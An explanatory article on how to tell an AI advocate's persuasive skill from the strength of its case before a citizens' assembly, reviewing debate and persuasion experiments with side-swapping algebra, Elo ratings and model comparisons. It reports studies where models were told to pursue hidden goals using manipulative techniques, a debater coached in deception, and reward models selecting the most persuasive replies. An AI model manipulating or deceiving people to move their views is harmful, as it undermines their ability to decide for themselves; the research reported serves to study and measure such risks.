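# When rival AI advocates before lay citizens are unequally persuasive

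## What does it mean for one AI advocate to be more persuasive than another?

An AI advocate is an AI system that argues for one position before people who will decide a question. For example, a city council considering a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours, might draw 100 residents at random and promise to follow their vote. Before voting, the residents would hear two AI advocates, one for the charge and one against. Assemblies like this already meet without AI advocates. In England, 53 randomly selected residents of Cambridge and the surrounding area deliberated on a similar problem, according to mySociety's *Greater Cambridge Citizens' Assembly on Congestion, Air Quality and Public Transport*.

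Suppose that 50 of the 100 residents favour the charge when they arrive and 60 favour it when they vote. The advocate for the charge had more persuasive strength than its rival, meaning that it moved this audience further when arguing for that position, but we can't tell why from the vote alone.

### Skill and case advantage

Perhaps the system arguing for the charge had more skill, which is the part of persuasive strength that an advocate keeps whichever position it argues. It would then have beaten its rival on any motion. Or perhaps the charge had a case advantage, which is the part that belongs to a position whoever argues it. The charge would then have gained ground with either system behind it.

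A position can have case advantage without being right. The advantage may come from truth or good evidence, but it may also come from residents' existing sympathies or from simplicity. Simplicity probably helps opponents of a congestion charge, who can say "You will pay to drive to work" while supporters must explain traffic volumes, bus revenue and air quality.

The organisers could look for the cause by repeating the debate with a second group of 100, also evenly split at the start, and having the two systems swap sides. Leaving chance aside, if 60 residents again favour the charge, the advantage came from the position. If only 40 do, it came from the system. A real result would probably fall somewhere in between, and a formula is needed to work out how much each contributed. Researchers who stage contests between AI systems already make this swap. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs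 Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) note that some answers are easier to defend than others, so they run each pairing twice, with the sides swapped, and average the results.

The cause matters because the remedies differ. If one system is more skilled, the ten extra votes reflect somebody's choice of supplier rather than anything about traffic. The organisers can give both sides the same system, and the residents lose no information. An advantage that comes from the case itself is harder to remedy. If the case for the charge is stronger because the evidence favours it, an organiser who weakens its advocate to even things up is hiding evidence that the residents need. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideal that "no force except that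 of the better argument" should count in deliberation. By that standard, an assembly should move towards the side with better support, but not towards a side just because its argument fits into a catchier sentence. If that happens, the sensible response may be to allow more time for the complicated case and leave both advocates as they are.

### What goes into an advocate

The advocates are language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to write replies. Prompting means giving the model written instructions, such as which side to take and how to argue it. Post-training is a second round of training in which developers refine a general model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

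An AI advocate's persuasiveness depends on its prompt and post-training as well as its underlying model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, raised the persuasiveness of some models by as much as 27% through prompting and 51% through post-training. So two campaigns could license the same model and still send unequally persuasive advocates to the assembly, because one wrote better instructions or paid for extra training.

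### Persuasion experiments

Most of the evidence about skill comes from experiments in which one AI talks to one person. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three of them, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated agreement with a political statement on a scale of 0 to 100. Those in the treatment group then exchanged between two and ten rounds of messages with a model under instructions to bring them to a set position, and everyone rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end:

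persuasive effect = average final agreement after the AI conversation − average final agreement in the control group

If residents who talked to the pro-charge advocate finished at 58 on average and the control group finished at 50, the effect would be 8 percentage points. The comparison needs a control group because people's answers also change for reasons unrelated to the advocate, such as thinking the matter over or answering more carefully the second time. Random assignment spreads those influences evenly over both groups, so subtracting one average from the other removes them.

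The meaning of a measured persuasive effect depends on what the control group did, which varies between studies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral topic, which also removes any effect of merely talking to a chatbot. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, had theirs read one-sided information cards. Their figures therefore show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. This is a harder test for the AI, so 8-point effects in the two studies would not be equivalent.

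Comparing studies can also mislead because they report persuasion in different units. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, asked Americans about two policies on a five-point scale, but counted the share of people on the advocate's side. In their first experiment, chatbots arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition raised support by about 20 percentage points, or 20 more supporters in every 100 people, over a placebo group that watched an unrelated video. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instead report average movement along a scale. The difference is large for an assembly that votes, because the same average movement can change every vote or none. If every resident moves from 30 to 40 on a scale of agreement, the effect is 10 points but no one crosses the midpoint of 50. A move from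 45 to 55 is also a 10-point effect, but it brings every resident over to the advocate's side.

Persuasion experiments of this kind can rank advocates, but each participant hears only one side, from one system, with no rival to reply. If the advocate for the charge moves people 10 points and the advocate against it moves them 7, predicting a 3-point lead for the charge assumes that each advocate's arguments keep their full force after the other has replied. An experiment with one advocate cannot test that assumption.

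### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two rival AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less informed judge chooses between them. The method comes from research on a different problem, how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In Khan and colleagues' version, the debaters write each round's arguments simultaneously, seeing only the earlier rounds, and after three rounds the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Researchers hope that neither side can get away with a claim its opponent can convincingly refute. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that this works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

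Michael and colleagues also compare debate with the usual alternative, consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions the expert. The assigned answer is right half the time. They doubled the consultant's word allowance so that judges had the same amount of argument to read per round in both procedures. Whatever judges gain in debate over consultancy therefore measures what the second advocate contributes. Consultancy resembles a persuasion experiment in which the correct answer is known. For the residents, it would be like hearing only the advocate for the charge, or only the one against, and having to guess what the other would have said.

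These studies use questions with known answers, which is both their strength and their main limit. Researchers can report accuracy, the share of judgments that are correct, alongside the win rate, the share of debates in which judges choose the answer a given advocate argued for. Khan and colleagues used comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) moved closer to public affairs by pairing true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft. Parts of the congestion question can be checked in the same way, such as whether traffic fell in another city after it introduced a charge. But researchers cannot mark residents right or wrong on whether shorter journeys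 for most people justify the cost to a hospital cleaner who drives in before the buses start.

A win rate also doesn't show whether judges changed their minds. A judge who favoured the charge both before and after the debate counts as a win for the advocate who defended it, even if the debate had no effect. Carro and colleagues therefore asked judges for their choice, and their confidence in it, before and after the debate. This let them count the judges who switched in either direction, and it brings their design nearer to a persuasion experiment.

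The theory behind debate assumes two equally capable debaters, and researchers usually design their experiments that way. Carro and colleagues put the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, on both sides. With skill held equal, any lopsidedness in the verdicts must come from the positions or the judges, so these debates are good for studying case advantage but poor for studying a gap in skill. Khan and colleagues matched stronger debaters against weaker ones in a tournament, but a language model judged it. The residents' situation, with unequal advocates, human judges and no answer key, falls between these two standard designs, so evidence about it has to come partly from each.

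### Reasons and manipulation

A persuasive effect or win rate doesn't show how an advocate got its result. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist, and divide it into two kinds. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. Some writers use the terms more narrowly. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) limits persuasion to giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. The broader usage suits the experiments better, because either rational persuasion or manipulation may have changed a rating.

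An advocate persuades rationally when it shows residents traffic counts from cities with a charge and tells them where the counts come from. It manipulates when it invents the counts, or when it tells the mother of an asthmatic child that a vote against the charge will bring on the next attack. Much real advocacy mixes the two. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice.

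Researchers can at least measure how manipulative an AI advocate is separately from how persuasive it is. Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. In one condition, they told a model to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the goal without the techniques and told it not to deceive. They measured how often manipulative cues appeared and how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the change, so a more manipulative advocate may not be a more persuasive one.

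Simon's test, whether people can inspect the reasons, is also harder to pass than it sounds. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's factual claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People could read the reasons on the screen, but they seem to have had little success in telling the sound ones from the unsound. Honest reasons can also mislead when they are incomplete. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone persuaded, on good grounds, to give a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to. An assembly hears a rival advocate partly to learn such missing facts, and a weak rival may fail to supply them.

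If one advocate is winning by manipulation, evening up the contest with a rival that manipulates equally well would make the vote closer but leave the residents worse off.

### Why the question is live in 2026

For most of the history of public argument, advocates were people, and the supply of brilliant ones was limited. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI now out-persuades expert humans, including champion debaters, in text conversations. They warn that contests which used to depend on human reasoning and rhetorical skill could come to depend on access to the most capable systems. A campaign with the best AI might then beat a rival with the stronger case, which in the terms of the congestion assembly means that skill would outweigh case advantage.

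During the 2026 midterm elections in the United States, a growing number of campaigns had AI agents hold text conversations with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The campaigns give the agents approved material, and the agents can hold thousands of conversations a day. They mostly try to learn what voters care about, but sometimes they try to change voters' minds.

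Whether any of this moves real elections is in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the results from studies have not carried over into the world. Simon thinks it is harder to get people's attention than to persuade them. That is a good reason to be calm about chatbots that text strangers, but it is much less reassuring about an assembly, where 100 residents have already set aside the time and agreed to listen.

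## How can an advocate's skill be separated from the strength of its case?

When two advocates debate a case twice, swapping sides in between, the gap in their skill helps the charge in one debate and hurts it in the other. Any advantage the charge has in the strength of its case helps it in both. Simple algebra can therefore recover both the skill gap and the case advantage from the two verdicts.

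The swap only works if the two debates are otherwise alike. The second debate needs new listeners, since the first group has already heard the arguments, and the organisers should draw both groups at random from the same pool. The advocates' instructions also have to match. Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same prompt except for the answer to defend. They had earlier tried giving the debater with the wrong answer tips on deception, but the judges' accuracy went up, usually because that debater admitted its answer was wrong.

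### Averaging over both sides

Khan and colleagues average each debater's win rate over the two assignments, and treat a debater above 50% as the more persuasive of the pair. They then convert the averages into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other:

average win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

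E1 and E2 are the two debaters' ratings. Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate, a 100-point lead predicts 64%, and a 200-point lead predicts 76%.

Khan and colleagues built the tournament's 20 debaters from four language models by varying how many draft arguments or critiques each debater generated before settling on an argument. Every debater faced four others, which made 40 matches. The debaters swapped sides within each match, producing 80 win rates in total, and a computer searched for the ratings that best predicted them.

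An averaged rating isolates skill by discarding the case. To bring the case back, Khan and colleagues also give each debater two separate ratings, one for arguing correct answers and one for arguing incorrect answers. When debater 1 has the correct answer, the prediction becomes:

win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 incorrect − E1 correct)/400))

The difference between a debater's ratings with and without the truth on its side measures how much the truth helps it. Sports statisticians use the same method for home advantage. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a version that treats a team at home and the same team on the road as two separate competitors, and a simpler version that assumes playing at home helps every team equally.

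### Adding the case to the formula

A city council has no list of correct answers, but it can put "for the charge" and "against the charge" where Khan and colleagues put "correct" and "incorrect". The simpler sporting version is the better place to start, because it needs only one number for the case. Call the advocates A and B, their skills sA and sB, and the case advantage of the charge c. Then:

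P(A wins arguing for the charge) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(sA − sB + c)/400))

When A argues against the charge, the case helps its opponent, so c changes sign:

P(A wins arguing against the charge) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(sA − sB − c)/400))

Chess statisticians need a term like c because White moves first. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, traces it to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver and fits an extended version to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open. Between evenly matched players of average strength, White wins 54.5% of the games that don't end in a draw, an advantage of about 32 Elo points.

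Suppose the council tries out its two advocates on a large number of recruits, each of whom hears one debate and picks a side. A wins 76% of the verdicts when it argues for the charge and 50% when it argues against. On the Elo scale, 76% is a lead of 200 points and 50% is a lead of zero, so:

sA − sB + c = 200

sA − sB − c = 0

Adding the equations gives a skill gap of 100 points, and subtracting the second from the first gives a case advantage of 100 points. With those two numbers, the council can predict the result of every possible pairing.

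| Arguing for the charge | Arguing against | Lead of the charge, in Elo points | Verdicts for the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 100 + 100 = 200 | 76% |
| B | A | −100 + 100 = 0 | 50% |
| Equally skilled advocates | | 0 + 100 = 100 | 64% |

In the second row's debate, B has the better case, but its lack of skill exactly cancels that advantage. A council that ran only this debate might wrongly conclude that the advocates were equally skilled and the two positions equally convincing.

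Ratings built from average win rates instead of the equations understate the gap in skill, and the error grows as the case becomes more lopsided. In the example, A's average win rate is 63%, which converts to a skill gap of 92 points instead of the true 100. With the same skill gap and a case advantage of 400 points, A would win 95% of verdicts when arguing the stronger side and 15% when arguing the weaker one. The average is 55%, which converts to a skill gap of only 34 points. The error is larger here because skill changes fewer verdicts when one position wins nearly every time.

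The council would also need more verdicts than one assembly can supply. With 100 independent verdicts in each arrangement, the margin of error is about 50 points either way on both the skill gap and the case advantage. With 1,000, it falls to about 17 points. Residents who listen to the same debate all react to the same lucky phrase or missed rebuttal, so 100 of them supply fewer than 100 independent verdicts on the advocates.

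### Where the formula breaks down

Two win rates are always enough to solve for two unknowns, even when the formula is wrong. If A's developer had trained it specially to argue for road pricing, A might be 200 points better than B when arguing for the charge and no better when arguing against it, while B does equally well on either side. The council would see the same win rates of 76% and 50%.

Having each system debate a copy of itself can tell these situations apart. If the simple formula holds, the charge gets 64% whichever system argues both sides. If A has special training, the charge gets 76% when A debates A and 50% when B debates B. In that case, the original figures still hold, but only as averages. A leads B by 100 points averaged across the two sides, and the charge's advantage is 100 points averaged across the two systems. A third advocate would provide another check, since three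 pairs debating in both arrangements give six win rates from which to estimate only two skill gaps and one case advantage.

Evidence is mixed on whether a good case helps every advocate equally. All the models in Khan and colleagues' tournament did better when arguing for correct answers, and the advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes a similar analysis in which every debater also did better with the correct answer, but the advantage did not clearly grow with rating. In chess, the advantage of playing White grows only slightly with skill. Glickman estimates that White wins 55.4% of decisive games between strong players, less than one percentage point more than between average players.

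An advocate's own leanings may also affect how persuasive it is. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four language models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, after first asking each model several times which side it took. All four earned higher ratings when arguing for the side they had chosen. However, the models seem to have made similar moral choices, so a model's rivals, and perhaps the AI judge, often preferred the same side it did. Some of the apparent benefit of belief may therefore be case advantage. Dilemmas on which two debaters disagree would help to settle this, because both would argue for their own side or both against it, and any remaining advantage would come from the case.

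Carro and colleagues also found that when debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. A council whose advocates speak in turn therefore needs four runs instead of two, so that each advocate argues each side once speaking first and once speaking second.

Both skill and case advantage can change with the subject. A rating that an advocate earned on science-fiction stories may not carry over to traffic policy, and some questions favor one side more than others do. One of the rating systems in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) estimates the difficulty of each question alongside the skill of each team of debaters. *Winning on the Merits* (2017), a statistical analysis of debates between people, classes about 31% of the topics raised within debates as strong for both sides, and others as strong for only one. An advocate can therefore improve its case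 by changing the subject, which blurs the line between skill and case. If the advocate for the charge steers the discussion from hospital cleaners' commutes to children's lungs, swapping the advocates will count that as skill only if its rival would not have thought of it.

A debater's rating also depends on who is judging. When three AI models judged the same transcripts from one of Khan and colleagues' matches, the weaker debater won 18% of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, 25% of Claude 2.1's and 30% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. These results imply a rating gap of about 145 to 260 points, depending on the judge. People may differ from all three models. Khan and colleagues also tested two debaters that AI judges had rated 139 points apart, and human judges reached very similar results with both. This comparison is indirect, because each debater argued against a copy of itself, but a council would be unwise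 to choose its advocates from AI judges' rankings.

A single rating for each advocate cannot represent circular results. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, the best-fitting ratings are all equal and predict 50% for every match. Khan and colleagues found that their Elo ratings agreed almost perfectly with those from another system, TrueSkill. But TrueSkill also places competitors on a single scale, so it would miss circular results too. It is safest to directly compare the two advocates that will meet.

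### Why case advantage is not merit

The council's number for the case records only how much better a position does than its opposite, before a given audience and under given rules, when the advocates are equally skilled. Someone will probably misread it as a measure of which side deserves to win. A position can do better because it is true, and this effect can be large. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges chose the correct answer in 88% of debates between copies of the same model, which equals a case advantage of about 350 points for the correct side.

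How much an advocate gains from being right depends on what it can show, though. The debaters in that experiment could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. When Khan and colleagues took the quotations away, AI judges became less accurate, although the correct answers were the same. Even with quotations, 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong involved a correct answer that was difficult to demonstrate by quoting the story. A council might run into the same problem if the best evidence for the charge were a traffic forecast that residents could not check.

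A position can also have a large advantage when the question has no correct answer. In Carro and colleagues' debates with simultaneous arguments, the judge chose the same side of a dilemma in about 85% of its verdicts on average, across every pairing of the models and both assignments of sides. Between equally skilled debaters, an 85% win rate corresponds to a case advantage of about 300 points, more than the 200 points separating the best of the four debaters from the worst. Many of the dilemmas were easy, such as whether to look up answers during an online exam. Still, Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part, and swapping the debaters' sides counts those beliefs as part of the case's strength.

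The charge's 100-point advantage in the congestion debate could have several explanations. Good evidence on air quality might add 180 points while the simplicity of the opposing case takes away 80. Or the evidence might be evenly balanced and the recruits might mostly be cyclists. The council can investigate by changing one condition at a time. If the charge's advantage grows when the advocates have an extra hour, its complexity was probably holding it back. If the advantage is much larger among cyclists than among drivers, sympathy or self-interest is probably involved, though drivers may also have good objections that cyclists have overlooked. None of these experiments measures the merit of the case. To assess that, someone has to judge the evidence and decide how much one resident's cleaner air should count against another's cost of getting to work.

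### When the outcome is a change of mind

Win rates also count listeners who never changed their minds, so the council can get a very different answer by measuring changes of opinion instead. Suppose 70 of 100 residents favour the charge when they arrive, and neither advocate changes anyone's mind. The charge wins 70% of the votes whichever advocate argues for it, which the formula converts to a case advantage of 147 points and no skill gap. Measured as a change in opinion, both are zero. Prior sympathy counts in full towards win rates, but it affects opinion change only if it makes people easier or harder to persuade.

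The swap works in much the same way for changes of opinion, but uses addition instead of the Elo curve. Suppose average agreement with the charge, on a scale of 0 to 100, rises by 8 points when A argues for it and B against, and falls by 2 points when they swap sides. The case advantage is half the sum of the two changes, or 3 points, and A's lead in skill is half the difference, or 5 points.

The estimated case advantage is reliable only if the study has a control group. Suppose residents who hear no advocates also become 3 points more favourable, just from thinking about the question. That drift is present in both runs, so the estimated case advantage includes it, and the true case advantage is zero. The skill gap is still 5 points, because the drift cancels when one run is subtracted from the other.

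*This House Debates AI* (2026) covers 100 debates between a language model and 20 experienced human debaters, with five people rating each debate. The raters' own views tended to shift towards the side they named as the winner, whether that was the model or the human. This doesn't show which came first, because a rater may have changed their mind after one side argued better, or may have thought that side argued better because they had come to agree with it.

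The limits of the rating scale can also distort measures of change. A resident who starts at 90 out of 100 can move up by only 10 points but down by 90. The advocate for a popular position may therefore seem to have a weak case only because ratings had little room to rise, and a brilliant advocate for that position may look little better than a mediocre one. The Elo scale partly accounts for this when the outcome is a vote. A 100-point advantage that raises support from 50% to 64% would raise it from 90% to only 94%. Average ratings don't include this adjustment, so researchers need to compare audiences with similar starting ratings.

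An advocate's skill can't be separated from the strength of its case if the two sides speak to people with different starting views. This could happen if researchers testing one advocate at a time had every participant hear the position they disagree with. The advocate for a new charge would then talk to opponents, whose support might average 20 out of 100, and the advocate against it would talk to supporters, who might average 65. The first could raise support by up to 80 points, while the second could lower it by at most 65. Opponents may also be more or less stubborn than supporters. A larger effect for the charge might therefore reflect the listeners rather than the case. Randomly assigning participants to hear one side, whatever their initial views, removes this difference. Researchers can then report the results separately for initial supporters and opponents to see whether the case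 advantage depends on who is listening.

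## How much do AI advocates differ in skill, and why?

Among the leading models that researchers compared in late 2025, the most persuasive raised support for its side by about 19 percentage points and the least persuasive by about 12. A model's instructions can make a bigger difference than this gap of about 7 points. Much of AI's persuasive power probably comes from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, although the evidence is mixed.

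Most of these results come from conversations between one AI and one person, where there is no opponent to swap sides with. Researchers can still isolate skill by having several models argue for the same position and assigning listeners to them at random. Any difference in persuasiveness too large to be due to chance then reflects skill.

### Comparing the leading models

For a council choosing a supplier, the most useful study is by Chen and colleagues, who tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 Americans. In their first experiment, in August 2025, chatbots argued either for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition or against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect on both issues, 22.4 points on tuition and 15.9 on the minimum wage. xAI's Grok 4 came last on tuition, and OpenAI's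 GPT-4.1 came last on the minimum wage.

Even the weakest chatbot on tuition raised support by 18.8 points, more than the 13.5 points from a campaign video with a human advocate. But the video lasted at most a minute and the typical conversation ran to seven turns, so people also spent more time with the chatbots.

The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants, and the models argued both sides of each issue. Every participant talked to a chatbot that opposed their view, which makes it hard to compare the positions, for the reasons given in the previous section. But Chen and colleagues assigned the models at random, so the models faced similar audiences. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets for the overall figures.

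| Model | Overall | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 (5.1) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 (2.9) | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 (4.2) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 (3.0) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

A true figure usually lies within two standard errors of its estimate, which gives Claude a range of about 9 to 29 points and Grok about 6 to 18. These ranges overlap, but much of the uncertainty comes from differences between the issues and sides, which tended to raise or lower all four models together and so affect the ranking less. On the minimum wage alone, each model's standard error is only 1.4 points. Claude beat Grok there by 6 points, about three times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Claude's 2.2-point lead over GPT-5 could easily be chance, and so could GPT-5's lead over Gemini.

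Claude's lead over GPT-5 may also depend on which side the models argue. It was about 5 points when they argued for a policy, and it disappeared when they argued against one. The estimates are too rough to be sure of this difference, but if it is real, a single skill rating for each advocate would not show it.

### Instructions can reorder the ranking

The last two columns of the table are a bigger problem for the ranking. Chen and colleagues gave half the chatbots a plain prompt to persuade and the other half an "information prompt" to persuade with facts and evidence. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt, so its respectable overall score averages a very good result and a poor one.

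The best and worst models differ by 6.9 points overall, which is less than the 9.4 points GPT-5 lost when given the information prompt. In the first experiment, the same prompt cut the result of GPT-5's predecessor, GPT-4.1, from 17.1 points to 12.7. A drop in two successive models is unlikely to be a fluke. Claude and Grok, however, did slightly better with the information prompt in both experiments.

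If both sides of the congestion debate used GPT-5, a campaign that told its model to use facts and figures could therefore be at a serious disadvantage. It might even have copied a prompt that worked very well for a different model in published research. So any test of skill needs to use the complete advocate, including the instructions it will have on the day.

### Newer models

Claude also leads in the main comparison of newer models. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, the latest version of their study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and report that Opus 4.6 consistently performed best. The newsletter Import AI (2026), whose author co-founded Anthropic, puts Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 ahead of the OpenAI, Google and xAI models in the same study. But all six models used the information prompt, which suited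 Claude and hurt GPT's performance in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Claude's lead might be smaller if each model had the prompt that suited it best.

A recent GPT model can still be persuasive with the information prompt. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used the prompt with a version of GPT-5.6 on 60 British policy issues, and agreement rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. But they chose issues on which AI had already proved persuasive, and they didn't test a plain prompt, which might have worked better.

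Other comparisons find little difference between models. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had chatbots steer 2,012 readers towards e-books that the researchers had picked at random as "sponsored". When a chatbot promoted these books and readers weren't told about the sponsorship, 61% chose one, compared with 22% of those using an ordinary search page. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, did not differ significantly. But each model had only about 80 readers in each version of the experiment, so the study could easily have missed a ten-point gap between two models.

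The ranking of advocates can also depend on which outcome is measured. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the increase in support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with the number of extra signatures (a correlation of 0.05). In a second experiment with eight persuasion strategies, the information prompt was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at winning signatures. A vote at the end of an assembly is probably closer to stating an opinion than to signing a petition, since the residents are already in the room and only have to choose. A campaign that wants people to turn out on polling day might need a different advocate.

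*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compares AI with human persuaders and attributes much of the variation in results to context.

### Size, training and personalisation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues designed their three experiments to find out what makes some models more persuasive than others. They first looked at scale, the amount of computation used in a model's initial training. Large and small commercial models are hard to compare on scale alone because developers refine them in different ways after that. So the researchers took open models of many sizes, which anyone can modify, and gave them all the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computation added about 1.8 points of persuasion.

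Among commercial models, the larger ones were not always more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), both of which are thought to be much larger. In a direct comparison, it also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points, though the two were apparently the same size and differed only in their post-training. Even a hundredfold increase in computation would add only an estimated 3.2 points.

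They then tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment had no clear effect. The other method used a second model, called a reward model, trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the advocate drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the open models' starting average of 7.3, and made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

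Personalisation increased persuasion less than its reputation would suggest. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some models each person's initial rating and their explanation of it, and in some cases also their age, ideology and party. This added 0.4 points to the persuasive effect on average, and no version added more than one point.

Strategy mattered more. The information prompt moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques with a strong reputation in political campaigning did worse than the bare instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which encourages people to talk about their own experiences.

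The researchers estimate that an advocate with the most persuasive mix of model, prompt, personalisation and training would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average advocate in their experiments. If one side of the congestion debate had that advocate and the other had an average one, the skill gap would be about as large as the gap between Claude and Grok in Chen and colleagues' second experiment, although the two studies use different units.

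A poorer campaign won't necessarily have the weaker advocate. Money buys access to the largest models, but most of the gain in persuasiveness comes from factors other than model size, and a good prompt costs almost nothing. A reward model is harder for a poorer campaign to get, because training one takes tens of thousands of conversations in which someone has recorded whether people changed their minds.

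### AI against skilled people

The gap in persuasive skill between AI and skilled people is about as wide as the gaps between AI models, and researchers have learned more from it about where the skill comes from. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people discuss one of ten British policy questions by text, without telling them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with a control group, and how many points further AI moved it.

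| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the positions they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, none of the people in the study had an estimated effect above the AI average. Individuals within each group differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the best human debater available would have been only slightly better than a typical one on this task.

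Coaching didn't help much. The debaters spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see which of their own conversations had worked. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

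AI's lead was larger with listeners who initially agreed less with its position, at 8.7 points among those at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. This may be partly because supporters have less room to move. Even so, the gap in persuasiveness between an AI and a human advocate would probably be larger in an assembly of sceptics than in one of sympathisers.

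The canvassers also tried to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had collected more than £800,000. After each conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Most or all of the effect had faded in both the political and the charity experiments when the researchers contacted people again months later.

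### The case for claim density

AI and human debaters obviously differ in throughput, the amount of text an advocate can produce in a given time. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore made some of the AIs take about 92 seconds to send about 55 words. These AIs' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

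This is strong evidence that throughput gave AI its advantage, because the researchers assigned the limit at random. It doesn't show which part of throughput mattered, because the limit shortened messages, made people wait longer for them, and cut fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

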